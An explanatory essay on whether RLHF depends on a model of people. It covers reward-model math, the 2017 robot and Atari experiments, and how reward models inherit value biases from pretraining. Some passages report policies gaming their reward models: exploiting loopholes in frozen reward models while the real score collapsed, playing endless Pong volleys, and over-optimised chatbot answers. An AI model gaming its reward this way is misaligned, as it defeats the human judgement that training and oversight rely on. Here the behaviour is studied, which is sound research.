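# Does preference training work without a human model, or does it use one learned in pretraining?

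## Preference training and four meanings of "human model"

Preference training shapes an AI system using human judgements about which of its outputs are better. A person reads two answers from a chatbot, or watches two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks one. Training on thousands of these choices steers the system towards the kind of output people chose. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

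An older question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do reliably what people want, is how much the builders of such systems have to understand about human minds. RLHF developed as a way around that question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts that work on RLHF began with the idea that basic preference signals might be enough to guide a system through problems whose goals are hard to specify. The method worked well enough to become a standard part of building AI assistants, without providing a theory of how the judges think. That looks like a counterexample to the claim that alignment requires understanding human cognition. The obvious reply is that language models had already learned a great deal about people from text, so a human model was present throughout but unstated. The answer depends largely on what "human model" means,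 because the phrase covers several quite different things. They are easier to tell apart after the steps of the training have been described.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In *pretraining*, engineers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. Helpfulness is not part of that objective. Lambert gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with pretraining only. The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through preference training and other later stages, names Bush, adds one sentence about the dates of the presidency and stops. The pretrained model could already supply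 the fact, but it had not learned to respond as if answering a question.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard recipe for getting from the one to the other. OpenAI first trained the pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This step is called *instruction tuning*. For the present question, it is useful to define "base model" as the model from which preference training starts, which in this recipe was already instruction-tuned, although many writers reserve the term for a network fresh from pretraining.

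Next, *raters*, the people who compare or score outputs, saw several responses to the same prompt and said which they preferred. The InstructGPT team used about 33,000 prompts for this. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which Lambert counts among the main reasons such data work so well. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some teams ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then keep only which answer they preferred.

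From the comparisons, engineers fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts raters' judgements. They take a language model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r. A formula called the Bradley-Terry rule connects these numbers to what raters do:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

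Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the rule predicts that raters will pick A 82 times in 100. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the answer the rater chose. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.70, and a much larger update narrows the gap between the scores. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

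In the last step the language model becomes the *policy*, the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person takes part in this loop. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, a policy that chases its score without restraint ends up with answers that score well and that nobody likes. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the policy maximises the average of

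r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The penalty keeps the training stable and also ties the result to the starting model. If the optimisation ran to completion, the probability of each answer would be proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β). If answers A and B from the earlier example were the only two possible, and the starting model wrote A 10% of the time, the trained policy would write A about 33% of the time with β at 1 and about 69% with β at 0.5. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever its score. Preference training in this form therefore reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. Lambert contrasts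 this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy starts from random weights and has no prior behaviour to preserve.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but replaces the score with the policy's own probabilities, measured relative to those of the starting model.

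### The counterexample as an argument

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell stated the disputed claim plainly in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), writing that to train AI to do what humans want, "we need to study humans". They argued that people have limited knowledge and various biases, and that the way a question is asked will interact with those biases to produce better or worse answers. They wanted experiments in which people play the part of the AI system, with no machine learning. More recently, *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) defends the claim, arguing that researchers must establish that ratings measure preferences before aggregating them. Some ratings may come from people with no settled view, or from the way the question was worded, and current practice may be fitting noise.

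Against this, the counterexample runs:

1. Preference training produces acceptable behaviour.
2. Preference training uses no human model.
3. So alignment does not require an understanding of human cognition.

The parts of this argument are easy to find separately. Lambert comes close to the second premise when explaining why people collect comparisons: "we cannot precisely model human rewards and preferences", at least not as a loss function that an engineer could write down. But Lambert draws no conclusion about what alignment requires, and another chapter of the same book describes human preferences as "what we are trying to model". These statements don't contradict each other because they use "model" in different senses. Nobody can write the preferences down, but a network can still be fitted to them.

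Irving and Askell knew of results that could serve as the counterexample. They described asking people a large number of questions and training on the answers, without any written rules about human values, and they noted that this already worked for Atari games and simple robot tasks. They still concluded that people need studying, because they expected raters to get some questions wrong. Examples include a medical malpractice question that needs both legal and medical knowledge, and the design of a transit system, which is too large for anyone to check quickly. Showing that training on good answers works does not address their worry about whether raters' answers are good.

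Still, the argument works against the claim that alignment *always* requires an understanding of human cognition, since one success without it is enough to refute that claim. It is much weaker against the claim that harder cases will require it. The word "acceptable" in the first premise is also a problem, because the people who find the behaviour acceptable often have the same limitations as the raters. But the second premise needs a definite meaning before any of these points can be assessed.

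### What "model-free" means

The technical term *model-free* can cause confusion. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that many RLHF systems use, is a *model-free* method, but this does not mean that RLHF works without any model of people.

The term has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, which describes a task by its states, the actions available, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) divides methods into model-based ones, which learn a model of the task and use it to solve the problem, and model-free ones, which look for a good policy directly. The label usually depends on whether the system has a learned model of how its environment changes. In Lambert's example, a model-based thermostat would learn how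 quickly the room warms with the heater on, and use that to plan. A model-free one would try things until it settled on a rule such as "heater on below 70 degrees". That rule contains no prediction about the room, but the room's physics shaped it, since it only makes sense in a room that heaters warm.

The same is true when the environment contains a person. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared three ways for a robot car to deal with a human driver. A model-free car learns only how to act. A black-box car learns to predict the driver's actions with a neural network and plans around the predictions. A "theory of mind" car also assumes that the driver is pursuing a reward and infers what that reward is. In their test, trucks block two of three lanes, and the robot does best by merging in front of the driver in the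 free lane so that the driver makes room. A model-free policy that learned to do this would depend on drivers giving way, though no part of it would output a prediction of the driver's actions. Swamy and colleagues write that a model-free agent "implicitly learns what it needs to know about the world".

Their results also bear on whether an explicit theory is useful. The theory-of-mind car needed the least data, and two versions of the black-box car did not appear to improve at all. The test was close to a best case for the theory, since the "driver" was a program that optimised exactly the kind of reward the theory assumed. The theory remained surprisingly useful when the researchers made it wrong, but partly because its wrong predictions happened to combine well with short-range planning. I infer only that a theory of people can save a lot of data, even where training could in principle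 do without one.

The label "model-free" is even less informative for language models. Lambert points out that standard RLHF has essentially no state transitions, since the policy answers a prompt from a dataset and the episode ends. The task has no dynamics to model, so leaving them out is hardly a flaw or a merit of the method. Taken literally, the survey's definition of a model includes the reward function, so RLHF with a reward model has learned half of a model, the half that concerns people. Either way, "model-free" describes the algorithm that updates the weights and not the information they contain. Here, the weights come from a network that has spent most of its training predicting human writing.

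### Four things the premise might deny

Someone who says that preference training uses no human model could be denying the presence of any of four things.

The most demanding meaning is a *designers' theory*, an explicit account of human cognition held by the people who build the system. Ordinary RLHF has little or no such theory, though its builders do need some practical knowledge of their raters. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in early work on language models, researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons but with their paid raters on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. A later team, working on a different task, reached 77% agreement with its raters by giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct contact with the researchers. The training depended on this knowledge about people, which is closer to good management than to cognitive science.

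A *choice rule* is the formula in the training loss that relates a rater's choices to the quality of the options. One such rule, Bradley-Terry, includes assumptions about human psychology. Kaufmann and colleagues trace choice rules to research on human choice in psychology and economics. In the derivation they give, a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule thus assumes that a rater has stable values and makes unsystematic mistakes. Psychologists have found, however, that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of the questions affect their answers.

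The Bradley-Terry rule is still a very thin model of human psychology. One common extension multiplies the gap in scores by a "rationality coefficient", which represents how reliably a rater picks the better option. At zero, the choice between the answers scored 2.0 and 0.5 is a coin toss; at 2, the rater picks the better one 95% of the time. The standard rule fixes the coefficient at 1 for everybody, so a gap of 1.5 means 82% whether the rater is comparing limericks or tax advice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the rule was developed for matching players in games and that it is unclear why it should suit scoring text. Because the same formula can rank both chess players and chatbot answers, it is a poor candidate for the understanding of human cognition that alignment was supposed to require.

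The *reward model* itself, which is fitted to ratings, may also count as a human model. That depends partly on the definition, and it does count under one well-known definition. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approving of whatever looks good to them, and uses "human models" to mean models of those procedures. Its example is a machine-learning model that takes descriptions of outcomes and predicts human yes/no approval with high accuracy. A good reward model is very nearly that, so under this definition the second premise is false of standard RLHF.

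The broad definition suits its purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that if an AI system knows what people will approve of, human approval is no longer an independent check on its work. That worry applies whether or not anyone understands the model. The counterexample, however, depends on whether someone does, and a defender can fairly answer that a network can predict approval without being a theory of cognition.

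The rater is a person, not a model, so human judgement enters the training directly while comparisons are being collected. The essay *starting thoughts on rlhf* illustrates the difference between a person's judgement and a model of it with a decision made on a friend's behalf. You can ask the friend, or you can consult your own sense of what the friend likes. RLHF does the first while collecting comparisons and the second while optimising the policy. In principle, a person could instead score each output as it appears. Some early systems did learn directly from human rewards, but the labour and waiting make this impractical at scale. Training that way would depend on human cognition without anyone, or anything, having a representation of it.

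The fourth meaning is an *inherited human model*, which is information about people that a network acquired in pretraining and that preference training then uses. A network might acquire such information because text is full of people consoling, persuading and correcting one another, and predicting that text well requires tracking what they are likely to say. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one brusque and one warm. Both manners are common in human writing. If the network already separates them, raters who prefer the warm reply only have to indicate which one they want, without teaching warmth from nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise thought that training on human text and video was much more likely to produce human models than training in a computer-generated virtual world. These are reasons to expect an inherited model, but they don't show that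 preference training relies on one.

The four are separable in practice, since for each there is a form of training that lacks it.

| Component | A form of training without it |
|---|---|
| Designers' theory | Ordinary RLHF, where engineers collect comparisons and write no account of how raters think |
| Choice rule | People give numerical scores and a network learns to predict the scores |
| Reward model | A person scores every output live, and the algorithm uses that number as the reward |
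| Inherited human model | Policy and reward model both start from random weights, as in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games |

The argument changes depending on which of these meanings the second premise uses. If the premise means that there is no designers' theory, it is close to true, and the conclusion is about what designers need to know. If it means that there is no inherited model, it is an empirical claim about particular networks, and it could be true of a robot and false of a chatbot. The reply to the counterexample also has a gap, because a language model could contain a rich model of people without its builders understanding human cognition any better.

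### Three tests for an inherited human model

Saying that a language model "already knows about people" is cheap unless something would count against it. Three tests give the claim some content.

A network passes the *read-out test* if the information can be extracted from it. Researchers can prompt the model and look at its answers, or they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal states and see whether it predicts, say, which of two answers a rater will prefer. The standard reward model resembles a probe, since it is a linear layer on top of a language model. But engineers normally adjust the whole network while training it, so its success does not show where the information came from. If it also succeeded with the network frozen and only the linear layer trained, that would be much clearer evidence that the network already contained the information. Even then, the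 network might not use that information in anything it does.

The *timing test* requires that the information was in the model before preference training, so the same read-out must also succeed on an earlier model. Crediting pretraining requires testing a model that has had only pretraining, because an instruction-tuned model has already been trained on thousands of responses that people wrote as examples of good answers. Even then, the distinction between pretraining and preference training is not always clear, because some developers now put human preferences into the pretraining data.

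This test looks easy to pass under a common view of the later training stages, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory. It holds that these stages draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed the later stages and left most of the pretraining alone. The gain fits the theory, but the later stages could also have taught the model something new, and a benchmark average doesn't measure knowledge about people. Lambert also expects the theory to hold only for lighter training. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and that share has been growing across the field. As it grows, one can assume less about which stage an ability came from.

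The *intervention test* is the hardest to pass and the most informative. It requires that changing what the starting model has learned about people changes what preference training produces. An experimenter would alter that information, keep the comparisons and the algorithm fixed, and compare the results. There is some reason to expect an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the assumption that pretraining yields a neutral starting point for later training to shape, and cites findings by Ji and colleagues (2025) that language models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. These findings are evidence that the starting point persists, but they are weaker evidence for an inherited human model, because a tendency to behave in a certain way need not involve any information about raters or users. Swapping one starting model for another has a similar weakness, since the two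 would also differ in grammar, factual knowledge and much else. The closer an experiment comes to changing only the information about people, the better it can show whether preference training uses that information.

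## Simulated robots and Atari games trained from human comparisons

One way to test whether preference training needs a human model learned in pretraining is to start from a network that has learned nothing about people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest example. It used human comparisons to train policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The policies began with random weights and never processed any human text.

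The researchers wanted to teach a system tasks whose goal people can recognise but can't easily write down as a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. To check that the method worked, they mostly used benchmark tasks that do have a reward function, which they hid from the system and used afterwards to measure the result.

### The training loop

Three processes trained two networks, a policy and a reward model. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted. In the second, software cut clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and showed them in pairs to a person, who picked the better clip, called a tie or clicked "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" pairs. The third process kept refitting the reward model to the comparisons. The processes ran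 asynchronously, so the policy's training didn't pause for new ratings, and the predicted reward it was trained on kept changing.

The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their predictions. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the rater those on which the networks disagreed most. This was meant to save raters' time, although random pairs worked better on some tasks.

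Christiano and colleagues removed other hints about the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives a learning algorithm a clue about the task, so they removed all variable-length episodes. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games, and the speedometer too in Enduro, a driving game. After these changes, human feedback was the policy's only guidance about what to do.

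### What the robots and game players learned

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also replaced the human rater with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these synthetic labels, training did slightly better than with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions had told raters to prefer a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk.

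The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but often did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true score. Policies trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy that explores at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, whereas raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

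In the best-known result, Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for this, and it isn't obvious how to write one.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, so small differences between human and synthetic labels are unreliable. The policies clearly learned most of the tasks, though. Training worked about as well with synthetic labels, which came from a program with no psychology, so the method does not require a human judge.

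### The human model that remained

These networks had no inherited human model, but some of the other things that "human model" can mean were present.

The designers used little theory about the human raters. Contractors received a sentence or two about each task. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes before judging it. These instructions drew on knowledge about the tasks and some common sense about how people get to know a game.

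The choice rule had more psychology in it. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, which they describe as a special case of a rule that the psychologists Luce and Shepard developed for human choice. They then assumed that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random, however obvious the comparison. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, write the adjustment out:

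P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05.

If one clip's predicted reward is higher by 2, the plain formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the rater prefers it, and the adjusted one gives 0.84. The effect is much larger for lopsided comparisons, since P′ can't exceed 0.95. If the gap is 10 and the rater clicks the wrong clip, the plain formula produces a loss of 10 and the adjusted one a loss of about 3, so a single misclick distorts the reward model far less.

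The assumption was a reasonable guess. It implies that raters get about 5% of obvious comparisons wrong, since half of all random answers are right by luck, and Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their own raters. But real mistakes are probably not spread evenly. People are more likely to make them when two clips look alike or the important detail is small. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, programmed artificial raters to make mistakes in such patterns and tested a method designed to filter out random mistakes. The patterned mistakes badly hurt the method's performance in some settings, and methods with no filter did better in most, which suggests that, at least with artificial raters, a wrong assumption about mistakes can lead to worse results than making no assumption.

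Adding up reward over a clip also assumes something about how people judge, and this assumption is more questionable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so the summed-reward rule predicts that people will prefer it. They propose instead that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a simulated delivery van, and their rule predicted these choices better than the summed-reward rule did.

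Their analysis also suggests a second reason why fixed-length episodes matter. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect a comparison between two equally long clips, so no one can tell from the comparisons which version is right. But the agent now gains a point per step and scores highest by never reaching the goal. If every episode has the same length, the extra points don't change what the agent should do. The researchers fixed the length to avoid leaking hints, but this also protected them from a weakness in their choice rule.

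The instructions to raters may also have helped. Contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and Atari raters were told to ignore how the player had got into its situation. This is close to asking people to judge as the choice rule assumed they would. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They trained people to follow a particular choice rule, and the people's answers came close to it. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training in a new domain, and their answers did not fit one of the rules, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. A mismatch between rule and rater can therefore be fixed by changing either one, but both approaches require knowing what the rule assumes.

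The reward model was a model of people, but only in the narrow sense that it predicted their judgments. For the robots, it was a network with two layers of 64 units that took in the robot's state and output a number. It could only predict which of two clips a rater would prefer, such as two clips of Hopper.

### Why the rater had to stay

In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

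Early clips show only what an unskilled policy does, so a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the goal. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, and it maximises reward scores that are guesses. This experiment used synthetic labels, so human error can't explain the failure, and even a rater who made no mistakes would need to see the new behaviour.

A reward model from a successful run has the same problem. Ibarz and colleagues froze several such models and trained new policies on them. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these policies did much worse than policies trained with continuing feedback. The new policies exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued, raters could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. The researchers saw persistent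 exploitation only with frozen reward models.

So the training still relied on human judgement. The reward model replaced the rater only between questions, and only for behaviour similar to what the rater had already seen. Chatbot training can do without a person in its last step partly because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers that raters compared, but a robot with random weights has no sensible starting behaviour to stay close to.

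Live raters also bring their own habits. In the follow-up study, raters of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, raters punished deaths that the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive. These raters were trying to teach, much like those whose encouragement helped in Enduro. Knowing something about how people teach would have helped the designers, even for games.

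### Tasks in which people are the subject

The 2017 experiments show that preference training can work without a human model learned in pretraining. How far this result extends depends on what the agents had to learn from the comparisons.

The human comparisons carried very little information. A usable comparison has three possible answers, so 5,500 of them carry at most about 8,700 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. That was enough because the goals were simple and the policies could learn everything else from the simulator. The true rewards in the robot tasks were all quadratic functions of the network's inputs, such as positions and velocities. An Atari policy trained for 50 million time steps and learned from them how the game responds to its moves, while raters judged less than 1% of its experience.

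A person needs a concept of a backflip to judge one, but the reward model only has to score the robot's movements higher when the person approves of them. It needs no other information about the person. Whether "talk to your manager about it" is good advice, however, depends on who is asking, what they are afraid of and how managers tend to react. A network that predicts verdicts on new pieces of advice has to represent these things somehow. A kilobyte of comparisons is too little data to learn them from, and there is no simulator of human life to practise in, so the information has to come from somewhere else.

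Recent work on preference training from scratch does little to test this argument, since much of it uses similar physical tasks without human raters. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) trained simulated robots and a lunar lander, among other tasks, with preferences that a program generated from the choice rule itself, so the rule was true of the "rater" by construction. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) keeps the 2017 style of reward model and uses scripted users with artificial mistakes. *MAPL* (2026) reports that other robotics researchers have replaced human raters with pretrained models, which means the grader brings back a human model learned in pretraining.

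Real raters can disagree with a task's true reward much more often than scripted ones do. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human comparisons of a simulated hand handling a pen, people contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time, more often than random choices would have. Either the raters could not tell what they were seeing or they wanted something other than what the reward measures, and the percentages alone don't show which.

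One recent task does include people. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to move through a crowd in a socially acceptable way. The simulated pedestrians follow a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. The researchers considered human raters too costly and too subjective, so they produced the preferences from a very short set of rules expressing their own account of good manners. A clip without a collision beats a clip with one. Otherwise, the robot that gets closer to its destination wins, with a small adjustment for time spent too near a pedestrian.

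The most informative case is a study of how to share money. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find a payout scheme that players of an investment game would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players, often with unequal starting funds, decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the scheme divides it among them. The study used no language model, but it did train networks to imitate people, because training against live players would have been too slow and expensive. These networks learned from recordings of how people played and voted, and the policy then learned to win the votes of these virtual players. Real players preferred its scheme to three standard ones, with vote shares ranging from 54.5% against a scheme that rewards the share of one's own funds contributed to 66.2%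 against an equal split.

The researchers then changed only the model of people, training a second scheme with virtual players who simply maximised their own winnings. Among 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the scheme trained on imitations of real people. The other scheme had paid out mainly to the poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. When all players started with equal funds, there was no reliable difference between the two schemes.

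This comes close to the intervention test, because changing the human model while keeping the rest of the training the same changed the result. It isn't evidence about pretraining, since the researchers built the human model for the purpose, and it represented the players' behaviour in the game as well as their votes. It also doesn't favour a designers' theory, because the explicit theory that people maximise their winnings did worse than a network that nobody had to understand.

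For text, the starting network normally already contains the human model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reward learning from human comparisons to language, starting from a pretrained model. It got good results on continuing a text in a given style, such as a positive tone, with only 5,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 2017 team used for a single Atari game. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states as a general rule that reward models for text always need a pretrained language model as their base.

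Preference training a language model from random weights would fail because raters would be comparing strings of random words and have nothing to prefer, not because the model knew nothing about people. Similarly, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and had to start the policy off with recordings of an expert player. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pretraining a small language model needs before it can learn storytelling from another model's scores. After 20 million words of pretraining, the scores stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. After 90 million, the same reinforcement learning lifted the model above one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. The model needed some pretraining, but the extra 70 million words taught it much besides human behaviour.

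## Reward models that keep the values of their base model

After preference training, a reward model keeps some of what its base model learned in pretraining about good and bad answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on the same comparisons score answers differently depending on the network they started from. Reward models built on Google's Gemma networks and on Meta's Llama networks give high scores to different values, and the difference goes back to pretraining.

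### Scoring every one-word answer

The study uses exhaustive token search, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Researchers take a value-laden question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Sorting the scores ranks every one-token answer, so no high-scoring one is missed. Answers have to be very short, because there are billions of possible answers even at two tokens.

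One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the method showed that the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

To test whether this result held more widely, Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They looked at where each model ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had built to measure *agency*, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

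For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words (like "freedom") higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words (like "love") higher. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. With bell-shaped data, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a good deal. Among their ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

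When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, and communion words ranked higher in the Llama-based models. This rules out the explanation that a reward model simply gives "love" a high score after any question, since the word would then also rank high as the worst thing. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a tendency to score certain words highly than like a value.

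These ten models also differ in size, and several developers built them with their own data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. In the 2025 analysis, the choice of base model alone accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens, but most of that disappeared once Christian and colleagues controlled for leaderboard position. The comparison of finished models is suggestive, but it can't establish where the difference comes from.

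### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the bias comes from the base model, it should be visible before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probability each model gave them as the next token after the question. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal when the question asked about the worst thing. So did the versions with pretraining only, so the finding meets even the strict form of the timing test.

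They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In the first section's formula for a fully optimised policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β). The formula can be run backwards. Given a starting model π₁ and a finished model π₂, the reward that would turn the one into the other is

r(prompt, answer) = β × log(π₂(answer | prompt) / π₁(answer | prompt)) + a constant for each prompt.

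This is the *implicit reward*. The formula describes how Llama and Gemma differ, even though Llama was not made by training Gemma on a reward. An exhaustive search can rank every token by its implicit reward. Computing this reward requires two models, unlike methods that compute a reward from the outputs of a single model.

Take some invented probabilities, with Gemma as π₁, Llama as π₂, β at 1 and the constant at zero:

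| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 40% | log 8 = 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 60% | 15% | log 0.25 = −1.39 | −0.52 |
| A stray piece of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | log 10,000 = 9.21 | 0.00 |

The stray code gets by far the highest implicit reward, although neither model would produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the weighted score in the last column. To check this score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

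Among the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in the comparison, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. No one had selected these words in advance, so the split between agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two networks, at least for this question. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

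### How much preference data overrides it

In the decisive experiment, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models under controlled conditions, starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and training settings for both. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from a separate collection. The researchers saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and used each one to search the whole vocabulary.

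In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first snapshot, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Training on the comparisons moved both models towards a common ranking, but they did not reach it. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy". Murthy and colleagues (2026), who traced value trade-offs through RLHF, also saw differences between base models narrow without disappearing.

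The final gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

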